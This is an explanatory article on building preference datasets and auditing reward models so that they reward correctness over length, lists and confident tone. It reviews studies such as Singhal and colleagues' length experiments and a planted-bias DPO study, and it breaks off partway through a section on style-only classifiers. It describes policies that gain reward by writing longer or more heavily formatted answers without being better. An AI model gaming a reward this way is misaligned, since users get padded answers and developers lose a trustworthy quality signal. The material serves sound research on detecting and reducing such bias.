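# Designing preference data so that reward models learn substance rather than style

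## How preference data can teach a model to prefer style

Preference data is a record of judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use it late in training, once a language model can already write fluently and follow instructions, to strengthen qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. The judgements come from paid contractors, users who click on the reply they like, and other language models.

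A preference judgement compares whole answers, which differ in many ways at once. Better answers may also be longer, more heavily formatted or warmer in tone, so a reward model trained on these judgements can learn to favour those features instead of the quality the developers meant to reward. Designing preference data means choosing prompts, answers and labels that let the model distinguish quality from style.

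### One prompt, two answers, one label

Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" One response reads, in full, "Because the cold air dries it out." The other explains that the starch in bread recrystallises, that this happens faster at fridge temperature than at room temperature, and that freezing nearly halts it. It ends with a short bulleted list of storage tips. A labeller picks the second response.

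The second response is right and the first is wrong, which is presumably why the labeller chose the second. But the second is also several times longer and includes a list, and the label records only which response was chosen, not why. Lambert points out in the current textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown, so both answers may be wrong.

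*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of using such labels that later work followed. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors, trained GPT-3 to imitate written demonstrations, and gathered the contractors' comparisons of model answers on about 33,000 prompts. They fitted a scoring model to the comparisons, then trained the language model to produce answers that scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

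### From labels to scores

The scoring model goes by the name of reward model. It is usually a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. To fit it, developers need a rule that links scores to choices, and most of them use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every response a positive strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, and the rule becomes:

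P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this rule. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

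That loss has no term for quality. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes a simple case in which the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two pools. The fitted score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the chosen pool to its frequency in the rejected pool. If 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones contain a bulleted list, and the pools are otherwise identical, a response with a list scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and one without scores about −0.41. The reward model will give the response with a list a 69% chance of being preferred to the one without, whatever caused the imbalance.

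### From scores to behaviour

Developers then use the scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the answers. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers, scores them and raises the probability of those that score well.

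This objective has an exact theoretical solution, which shows why small style effects grow. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. In the example above, a list adds 0.81 points to the reward. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of writing a list by e^8.1, or more than 3,000, which turns a 60/40 tilt in the data into near certainty. Real training stops short of this ideal but moves in the same direction.

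Best-of-N sampling is a less compute-intensive way to use a reward model. It draws N answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. In Lambert's example, four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is kept. Any style that the reward model scores highly has the same advantage here, and a larger N increases the number of candidates it can be selected from.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the exact solution around. If the ideal policy π is the starting model π₀ reweighted by e^(r/β), then the score of an answer must equal β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry rule compares two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

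−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Under DPO, the policy doubles as its own reward model. This is simpler and takes less compute than training a separate reward model, but it removes a chance to catch stylistic bias early. Developers can test whether a separate reward model favors bullet points before they train any policy on its scores, whereas under DPO a skew in the preference pairs directly affects how the policy writes.

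### Substance and style in one formula

It helps to split the score difference into two parts:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b × difference in substance + g × difference in style)

Substance here means the quality the data should reward, such as correctness. Style means a measurable surface property, such as length. The weight b is how much substance counts, and g is how much style counts. Training should recover b and keep g at the value the developers intend, which is often zero.

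Suppose b is 2 for a correct answer over an incorrect one, and g has risen to 0.5 for every hundred extra words. At equal length, the correct answer wins 88% of the time. If the incorrect answer is 400 words longer, the two tie, and if it is 800 words longer, it wins 88% of the time. A policy that can add words more easily than it can give correct answers therefore has an incentive to write longer ones.

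The right value for g is not always zero. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, which readers want more of in a summary than in creative writing. Lambert goes further and argues that style is closely tied to the information it presents, so a model with better style is a better model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) aims for a reward that does not increase with extra words alone when correctness is held fixed, which is a narrower goal than neutrality about length everywhere.

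### History: the length experiments of 2023

By 2023 several groups had noticed that answers grew longer after preference training, and had largely dismissed this as a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how much of the improvement from this training came from longer answers. They used LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and three datasets that were labelled in different ways. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred of two technical answers was the one with more upvotes on the StackExchange sites. RLCD had no labeller. A model wrote the rejected responses under prompts altered with phrases such as "generate unhelpful outputs", so the label for each response followed from the prompt used to generate it.

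In their most telling test, they trained one policy on the reward model's scores, as usual, and a second without the reward model, using a reward that depended only on an answer's length in tokens (word fragments) and peaked at a set target. A panel of language models, standing in for human raters, then compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model.

| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Share of reward gain not due to length |
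|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 58% | 56% | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 58% | 59% | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 63% | 64% | 27% |

A reward with no information about quality did about as well as reward models that were supposed to measure it. The last column comes from a separate analysis of the ordinary policies. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token bands and measured how much of the increase in score occurred within a band. On WebGPT, where answers had grown from 100 tokens to 230, the share was only 2%. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training shared a band. For a policy trained with a heavier drift penalty, whose answers stayed shorter, the share was 15%, which is still small.

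Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated raters may themselves like long answers. As a control, they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the raters were responding to more than length. Training towards a length, while the penalty held the policy near its starting point, seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well; without the penalty the win rate fell to 53%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the reward models than about the raters, and it does not prove that raters valued only length.

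The reward models' scores on their own training pairs also suggest a preference for length. On most pairs, the two answers scored almost the same. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when the model was confidently wrong. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that reward also rose with length across 4,000 model answers scored by a reward model trained on a different dataset, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

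The problem persists in later models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) still treats length as a recurring bias with both reward models and DPO, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces a wider set of stylistic biases to skews in the training pairs.

### Two ways for style to get in

In the RLCD data, the longer answer was the chosen one in 63.1% of pairs, the highest rate of the three datasets, even though nobody's taste influenced the labels. Helpful answers tended to be longer than unhelpful ones, so a labeller who cared only about substance would also have chosen the longer answer more often.

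If such a labeller's true g is zero, a reward model fitted to the labels can in principle learn a g of zero too, but only if the data contain every relevant combination of substance and style, a condition known as overlap. If every correct answer in the dataset is also long, a model that rewards only correctness and a model that rewards only length fit the labels equally well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that the two effects are impossible to separate when they are perfectly correlated, and that separating them takes a lot of data when the correlation is strong.

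A reward model can also learn to prefer style because it usually detects style more easily than substance. Suppose a model identifies the correct answer 70% of the time, and the better answer in its training data is the longer one 80% of the time. If the two cues err independently, the best-fitting weights are log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for the model's judgment of correctness and log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for length. When the cues conflict, the model therefore prefers the longer answer, because doing so fits the training labels better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this pattern in mathematics, where checking an answer is hard and reward models rely on how detailed the solution looks.

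A preference for style can also come from the labellers. Given two equally good answers, they may prefer the longer one. Lambert suggests that a longer answer can feel more thorough and trustworthy to someone judging quickly. In this case, g is above zero in the judgements themselves.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) took ordinary response pairs, signed each response with a first name that signals gender and race, and had 60 simulated labellers vote with a planted bias towards certain names. The bias averaged about one point of score, enough for a typical labeller to pick the favoured name 73% of the time between otherwise equal answers. The policy used the names evenly before DPO training, but afterwards it used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96. A bias that most labellers share does not cancel out over thousands of votes, as random errors would.

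These two causes need different fixes. When length correlates with correctness in the answers themselves, the labels are sound but the dataset lacks short correct answers and long wrong ones, so developers should add them. Hiring more careful labellers would change little. When the labellers favour length, adding these answers helps much less, because the labellers will choose some of the long wrong ones. A bigger, better balanced dataset will then only measure their bias more precisely. Developers have to either improve the labels, through clearer instructions or an answer key, or estimate the bias during training and remove its effect.

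Showing labellers pairs with the same content at different lengths helps to tell which case applies. If they split evenly, their taste is not the source. If they prefer the longer version, someone still has to decide whether that preference is a mistake. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone cannot settle this, because a feature that adds value and a bias that every labeller shares produce identical data.

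Many preference datasets mix style with substance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who write their own prompts and then judge the replies. These experts ask about niche topics, which draw long answers full of jargon, and they like such answers more than other users would. A reward model trained on their votes pooled with everyone else's may learn to favor jargon for all users.

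### Matching, blocking and counterfactual comparison

Researchers in other fields have long faced the same difficulty, and three of their methods carry over to preference data.

Matching means keeping or forming preference pairs whose two responses are nearly equal in a style feature such as length. A coach could use the same method to test whether a new shoe makes runners faster. Keen runners buy more shoes, so the coach would pair each buyer with a non-buyer of the same age and the same race time last year. In matched preference pairs, the style difference in the formula is close to zero, so the label gives information only about b, even if the labellers are biased. But these pairs contain no information about g, so a model cannot learn from them that length should not count.

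Blocking comes from farming. To compare two fertilisers on a field that slopes from wet to dry, a farmer marks out strips along the slope and uses both fertilisers in every strip, so that neither gets all the good ground. Developers apply the same method to preference pairs by grouping them by length gap and balancing the labels within each group, so that the longer answer wins as often as it loses. Bradley and Terry's paper, whose title begins "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs", belongs to this tradition. Singhal and colleagues tried this kind of balancing, which removed nearly all of the link between length and reward on two of their datasets but hardly any on RLCD.

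A counterfactual comparison changes one attribute and keeps everything else the same. Economists who study hiring discrimination send employers the same CV under different names, so that a gap in the replies can only come from the name. Ferrara and colleagues took their signatures from the name lists of such audits. The equivalent in preference data is to rewrite a response so that only one attribute changes. A rewrite might change a fact but keep the wording, which isolates substance, or it might keep every fact and add words. *One Bias After Another* took the second approach, using a model to lengthen correct solutions to school mathematics problems to an average of 477 words. Warmth and hedging are harder to change separately than a name on a CV because they run through the sentences of an answer, and removing them may also remove some of the content.

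## Deciding which attribute to reward and which differences to hold fixed

Developers have to decide what they want to reward before they can say which features of an answer are confounds. Extra length is a fault when an answer repeats itself but a merit when it adds a step the reader needs, and a word count doesn't distinguish these cases. Labels don't always help either, since Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes look the same whether a feature adds value or every labeller shares a bias towards it. Developers therefore can't get the decision from the data, and they have to make it before collecting any because it determines which pairs are worth collecting. Matching pairs on length, for instance, only helps if length should not count.

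### Where a label comes from

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The graph behind a preference label has five parts: the prompt, the substance of the responses, their style, the labeller and the label. Arrows run from the prompt to both substance and style, since a question about tax law draws different facts and a more formal tone than a question about a birthday party. Another arrow runs from substance to style, because an extra fact takes extra words. Substance, style and the labeller each have an arrow to the label. If labellers write their own prompts, as chatbot users do, an arrow also runs from the labeller to the prompt.

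Length can correlate with the label for several of these reasons. It may only coincide with quality, as when the more accurate model also happens to write longer answers. It may contribute to quality, as when an answer is longer because it includes a needed step. Or the user may have asked for a long answer, which makes length part of the task. The same distinctions apply to lists, hedging and warmth.

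### One prompt, three cases

Take the prompt "How do I bleed a radiator?" and this 29-word answer: "Turn the heating off and let the radiator cool. Open the valve at the top with a radiator key until the hissing stops and water appears, then close it."

Suppose a talkative model gives correct instructions but opens by praising the question and closes with good wishes, while a terse model sends the reader to the wrong valve. A labeller picks the talkative model's answer because it is correct. The answer's length only happens to coincide with its correctness, so developers lose nothing by holding length fixed or by adding short correct answers and long incorrect ones to the data.

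The original answer would be better with one more sentence: "Then check the boiler's pressure gauge and top the system up if it has dropped." Bleeding a sealed heating system lowers its pressure, and some boilers shut down if the pressure falls too far, so these 15 extra words make the answer more useful.

Finally, suppose the user writes, "One line please, I'm standing here with the key." The short answer is now better, and it may have to leave out the pressure check. If the user had written, "I've never done this, take me through it slowly", a longer answer would be better. Pairs of equal length would remove the difference in length that these users' requests are about.

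Holding length fixed does the most hidden damage when longer answers are better because of what the extra words say. If the pressure check adds one point to an answer's score and labellers are indifferent to length itself, the 44-word answer should beat the 29-word one 73% of the time. A developer who keeps only pairs of nearly equal length throws this pair away. One who trims the longer answer to 29 words but keeps the pressure check has to cut something else, perhaps the advice to let the radiator cool, so each answer then omits something the other includes. A developer could also estimate how much each extra word adds to the score and subtract that amount. If extra words in the data always come from extra steps, the estimate will be a fifteenth of a point per word. Subtracting it for all 15 extra words removes the whole point, and the two answers tie.

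Padding the shorter answer with 15 words of filler avoids these problems, because the comparison is then between a useful step and useless words. Developers should hold fixed the amount of text that adds nothing, which takes more work than counting words because it requires judging the content.

### How much of length is information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate useful length from useless length by splitting a response's perceived quality into two parts. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much information the response contains that the prompt does not already determine. They assume that quality rises with the sum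 of the two parts.

To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval under different instructions. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge model, here also GPT-4, compares each answer with a reference answer. Answers pasted three times over were longer but no more informative, and they lost to the single copies more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost, although their entropy was close to that of ordinary answers. When the instructions asked only for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The judge was therefore not rewarding length for its own sake. The result for unrelated detail also shows that entropy is a limited measure, because it includes irrelevant information as well as relevant information.

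People's preferences are more informative here. Hu and colleagues asked human judges to compare GPT-4's answers with the standard references, and then with new references whose word counts fell in the same 200-word range as each answer's.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate, standard references | Human win rate, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
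| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

In each row, matching the references' lengths moved the figure a little under halfway to 50%. That reduction may reflect more than length bias. The new references differed in content as well as length, so some of the lost preference may have been for information that readers had good reason to want. Hu and colleagues concede that fitting an answer to a given length can change its meaning or quality. The human figures therefore give an upper limit on how much of the preference was for length alone, and only if matching left the references as good as before in every other way.

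They also applied the method to DPO. DPO raised the win rate of the open 70-billion-parameter model TÜLU 2 by 8.3 percentage points with the standard references and by 7.0 points with references of similar length. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.2. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so the results reflect its preferences, but they suggest that longer answers accounted for a minority of the improvement.

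### Style as something readers want

Some researchers object to treating style as a nuisance. People differ in how much detail, warmth or technical language they like, and a reward model that ignores these differences will serve many of them badly. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this view. It combines 18 profiles of moral and cultural values, taken from World Values Survey respondents, with 16 profiles of stylistic preferences covering verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Six models, some trained reward models and some general language models acting as judges, had to pick the response that suited a given user.

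The best model's accuracy rose from 42% with no information about the user to about 75% with the full profile, which contained roughly 200 statements about values and four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%. That last figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions. Still, it shows that the answers did contain the differences, and that models failed to pick out the parts of a long profile that mattered.

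Two of their other results support the usual worry about style. Without any profile, five of the six models leaned towards verbose answers, although nobody had asked for them. When one response matched only the user's values and the other matched only their style, all six models favoured the stylistic match, by an average of 33 percentage points. The imbalance persisted when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style. The instructions gave no order of priority, so choosing style was not strictly a mistake, but few people would want an assistant to put their preference for short sentences ahead of their religious convictions.

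In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) put the request for a style in the prompt. Starting from 1,097 prompts, they had language models write four answers to each, differing in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, they matched a terse, formal answer with a request for a precise legal definition, and another answer with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. They checked the mathematics and code answers for correctness, so a reward model could not succeed on those questions by spotting mistakes.

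Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best score for choosing the suitable answer from a pair was 70.0%, where guessing gives 50%, and the best score for picking the right answer from all four was 49.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Rewording the same request often changed the ranking too. The most accurate of the dedicated reward models ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time. The prompts and answers came from language models rather than users, and Zhou and Li trained no policies, so a better score on this benchmark may not lead to better answers in use.

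Both benchmarks make a good case against training a reward model to ignore style. They don't show that it should favour any style by default, because in both, the input states what the user wants. In the formula from the previous section, the weight g on a style feature such as length should be positive when the user asks for detail and negative when the user asks for one line. It can be zero when the user gives no sign either way. The remaining disagreement is about this last case. Lambert's argument that good style makes a better model implies a positive default weight on some features, such as clear paragraphs. Developers who accept that argument should write the default down rather than let the labels set it.

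### What the data must contain

The graph also shows what preference data must contain for a reward model to learn any of this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive these requirements using the potential outcomes framework from statistics. Each person has a label they would give to any pair of responses, but the data include only the label for the pair they saw. The aim is to predict the missing labels, including the one they would have given if one feature of a response had been different.

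Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use three assumptions to infer the difference in reward between two responses from preference data. Consistency means that the recorded label is the one the person would give to that pair. Unconfoundedness means that the pairs a person sees are unrelated to that person's preferences. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and responses had some chance of appearing. No dataset of free text satisfies positivity literally, because almost every answer is unique. They therefore assume that a limited set of features captures everything in the text that affects the reward, and that the data have overlap in those features. They note that these assumptions are sufficient but may not all be necessary.

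Overlap is hardest to get when better answers tend to be longer. For example, few complete answers are brief. Missing combinations like this can do harm that an ordinary test does not reveal, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed with UltraFeedback. In this dataset, GPT-4 scored each response separately for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction following. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction following, and labelled pairs accordingly. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 between the two qualities, and trained reward models on only the texts and labels.

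As the correlation rose from zero to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs resembling the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data would have missed most of this drop.

The explanation is a shortage of informative pairs. If the differences in the two qualities follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in which the qualities favour opposite responses is:

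1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

That gives 50% of pairs at zero correlation, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Only these pairs show how the labeller trades one quality against the other. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so 0.6 is the realistic setting. Both qualities in this experiment concern substance, but the same arithmetic applies to correctness and length.

### When the labeller's aim is unknown

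Unconfoundedness fails when people's aims affect both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer. In Anthropic's comparisons, for example, some labellers wrote ordinary requests and judged which reply was more helpful, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and judged which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both can't easily learn which reply to a provocative prompt a labeller would find more helpful, because nobody in the original data judged those replies for helpfulness.

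Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of this dataset to which other researchers had added artificial labels for the missing combinations. They varied the share of training pairs in which prompt and aim matched from 50% to 100%, as in the original dataset, and trained three designs of reward model. The first took the labeller's aim as an extra input, and the second had a separate output for each aim. The third also had a training penalty that applied when the aim could be predicted from its internal representation, to prevent it from using the type of prompt as a shortcut.

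| Share of training pairs in which prompt and aim match | Accuracy on mismatched pairs, aim as input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With no mismatched pairs in training, all three designs did little better than chance, and the most elaborate did slightly worse than the simplest. When a tenth of the 30,000 training pairs were mismatched, the most elaborate design gained more than five points and overtook the simplest. Better design increased the benefit of mismatched pairs but could not make up for their absence.

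These models were given each labeller's aim, which most preference datasets do not record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking labellers for a short reason with each choice, or inferring aims from background information. They also argue for collecting targeted comparisons instead of relying on whatever users happen to produce. Developers would generate pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, spread them across groups of users, and concentrate on the cases where the reward model is least certain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments show how much worse reward models perform when combinations are missing, which is a reason to try targeted collection, but they did not collect data this way and so did not measure how well it works.

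### Turning the decision into labelling instructions

Once developers know what they want to reward, they have to get labellers to judge that and nothing else. An obvious method is to ask one question per attribute. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), labellers rated each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five questions but used at least three labellers per response instead of one. Its guidelines distinguish useful from useless length well. Under correctness, labellers can tick a box for "key information is missing", which lets them penalise the radiator answer that omits the pressure check without saying anything about its length. The verbosity rating depends on what the prompt calls for, so two answers of equal length can get different ratings.

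In one of the guidelines' worked examples, the prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The replies "No" and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" both get full marks for correctness, but the second loses a point for helpfulness. "Yes or No" is a request for a style, and the guidelines score whether a reply follows it under helpfulness, not correctness.

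The next table gives the agreement between labellers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and each rating's correlation with helpfulness.

| Attribute | Agreement, first attempt | Agreement, released data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

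The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in the earlier dataset to 0.06, which is encouraging. The agreement figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Wang and colleagues and their contractor clarified the guidelines as they went and discarded about half of all the ratings, including many from labellers who disagreed with the rest. The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness may mean that labellers care mostly about correctness, or that they form one impression of an answer and use it for both ratings.

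Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found good evidence that a flaw in one attribute of an answer can affect how labellers judge its other attributes. They asked one group to mark specific errors in model answers and another to rate overall quality. Some answers belonged to a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less accurate. Although the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms, the first group marked these answers as containing more factual errors and more contradictions.

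Tone affected the error marks as well. Hosking and colleagues had models answer assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. The labellers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the cautious answers actually contained fewer. Asking about accuracy separately therefore doesn't remove the influence of a confident tone. More precise instructions and better informed labellers should help. Giving each question to a different person might also help, because one person's impression couldn't then affect every rating.

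Training on separate ratings can give better reward models, but the results vary between datasets. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on their data scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of pairs with a known better answer. The same base model scored 73.9% after training on Anthropic's simple choices and 66.1% after training on the original *HelpSteer* data. The original data used the same five questions as the newer dataset, so the questions alone can't explain the higher score. The newer dataset had more labellers per response, and stronger models wrote the answers.

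In a cleaner comparison, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 60,908 UltraFeedback examples, choosing the better response either by GPT-4's single overall score or by the average of its separate scores. Using the separate scores raised the model's average across their benchmarks from 60.3 to 61.0 and its truthfulness score from 67.6 to 69.3. The gain is small, and they did not test whether it came with less stylistic bias.

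Even without this gain, separate ratings let developers change how much they reward style without paying for new labels. Wang and colleagues weighted correctness at 0.8 and verbosity at −0.4 when they tuned their 70-billion-parameter reward model for RewardBench. When they trained policies with PPO, they left verbosity out of the reward, and the average answer length barely changed, from 1,514 characters to 1,497.

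Labellers should also be able to declare a tie. If they have to choose between two equally good answers, they may choose by length, which is always visible. Suppose that 30% of pairs are true ties, that labellers pick the longer answer in 70% of those, and that the longer answer wins half of the remaining pairs. The longer answer then wins 56% of all pairs, about the rate that Singhal and colleagues found in WebGPT.

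Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with equal helpfulness scores before DPO, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training pairs. Dropping them avoids arbitrary labels but discards useful evidence. If two answers tie on quality but differ by 200 words, the pair shows that the extra words didn't improve the answer. Developers can keep such a pair by labeling each response as having a 50% chance of being the better one. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the reward model scores the two responses equally.

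Finally, developers should hide any information that labellers should not use, starting with who wrote the response. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that adding a line such as "Elon Musk backs this model" to a description of a business model shifted a language model's annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that when the stated author changed, 14 language models judging literary style reversed their preference on criteria such as voice and genre fit in more than a quarter of cases. The text of a response can also reveal its source, so developers should remove the model's name and any remarks about the company that built it.

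The argument for removing formatting before labellers judge an answer extends these results, which are about names. Removing it is reasonable for a question about correctness, since bold type can't make a claim true. But formatting, like length, can make an answer better. Numbered steps help someone bleeding a radiator, and a Python program stops working without its indentation. Developers could ask labellers to judge correctness from plain text, keeping any layout that affects meaning, and then show them the formatted version and ask whether the format suits the prompt. Labellers would have to read every answer twice, so developers may want to find out first how strongly formatting sways them, and whether people and model judges respond to it in the same way.

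## Measuring how far length, formatting and tone drive labels and scores

Developers can audit preference data before training on it, and audit the reward model after training. They need both checks because a slight stylistic bias in the labels can become a large one in the scores. It makes sense to start with simple counts, which take little effort, and then run controlled tests, which take more work but show what makes a score change.

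### Counting the pairs that differ

Each style feature needs a definition that a program can apply. Length can be measured in words, characters or tokens. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraphing by counting line breaks, and hedging can be measured by counting words such as "possibly". Jargon and vagueness have no simple marker to count, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used GPT-4o to label each response for both features.

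The developer then sets aside every pair in which both responses have the feature or neither does, since those pairs can't show whether the labels favour it. For the remaining pairs, the developer reports how often the chosen response has the feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for 2,500 pairs from an open collection by the company Skywork that was used to train several well-known reward models. A response formatted as a list was chosen 65.5% of the time when the other response wasn't, and a response containing jargon was chosen 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

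Under the Bradley–Terry rule, 65.5% corresponds to a score difference of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points. A reward model with no other information would add that much for a list. The figure for jargon corresponds to 0.18 points and may be due to chance. If 300 of the pairs differ in jargon, chance will often move the share by three percentage points.

A cruder method is to compare how common a feature is among all chosen and all rejected responses. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this for several datasets. The table lists the figure for chosen responses first and rejected responses second.

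| Dataset | Labeller | Average words | With bold text | With a list | With an exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | Chatbot users | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% | 18.5% / 15.8% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 23.3% / 21.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, one quality at a time | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 22.5% / 24.0% |

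These figures show which way preferences lean but not how strongly. Among the chatbot users, lists were 7.2 percentage points more common in chosen responses. If half of all pairs differed in having a list, the response with the list won 57% of those pairs, but if only 30% differed, it won 62%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's labels favour most of these features more than people's do, but GPT-4 and the people judged different answers. AlpacaEval compares answers from 258 models with GPT-4's own, so the large gap in bold text partly reflects which models write in bold.

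For a feature that comes in amounts, the equivalent figure is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has more of it. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports this share along with the averages, which is a good format to copy. The study compared reward models trained to prefer harmful advice with a control trained to prefer politeness. The harmful datasets were nearly balanced. In the medical one, chosen responses averaged 221 tokens and 5.8 hedging words, and rejected ones averaged 235 tokens and 5.9 hedging words. In the control data, chosen responses averaged 139 tokens against 107 for rejected ones and had 37% more hedging words. The chosen response also contained an exclamation mark in 41% of the control pairs and the rejected response never did, so a model could identify the chosen response in those pairs from the exclamation mark alone.

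Counts for a whole dataset can also hide preferences that cancel out across topics. For example, labellers may prefer lists in answers about recipes and dislike them in answers about grief. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups responses by topic, measures which features labellers favour within each group, and keeps only the effects that point the same way in two separate halves of the data. Comparing the halves is important because a search through hundreds of combinations of topic and feature will find many effects that look large only by chance.

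All of this assumes that the developer knows which features to count. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that predict a label and reports results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In the safety part, the odds that a response was labeled the better one were 161 times as high if it was an apologetic refusal. That pattern is reasonable, since refusing is often the right answer to a dangerous request. Other predictive features are harder to justify, including Markdown headings in the part on factual accuracy and a teacherly opening in the part on mathematics. The search examined only the labels, so it can't show that any reward model uses these cues.

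### A classifier that sees only style

A dozen small tilts can add up to a large one. A style-only classifier measures their combined effect by trying to tell chosen from rejected responses without access to what they mean. The simplest version is the formula from the first section with the substance term left out:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(g₁ × difference in length + g₂ × difference in list items + …)

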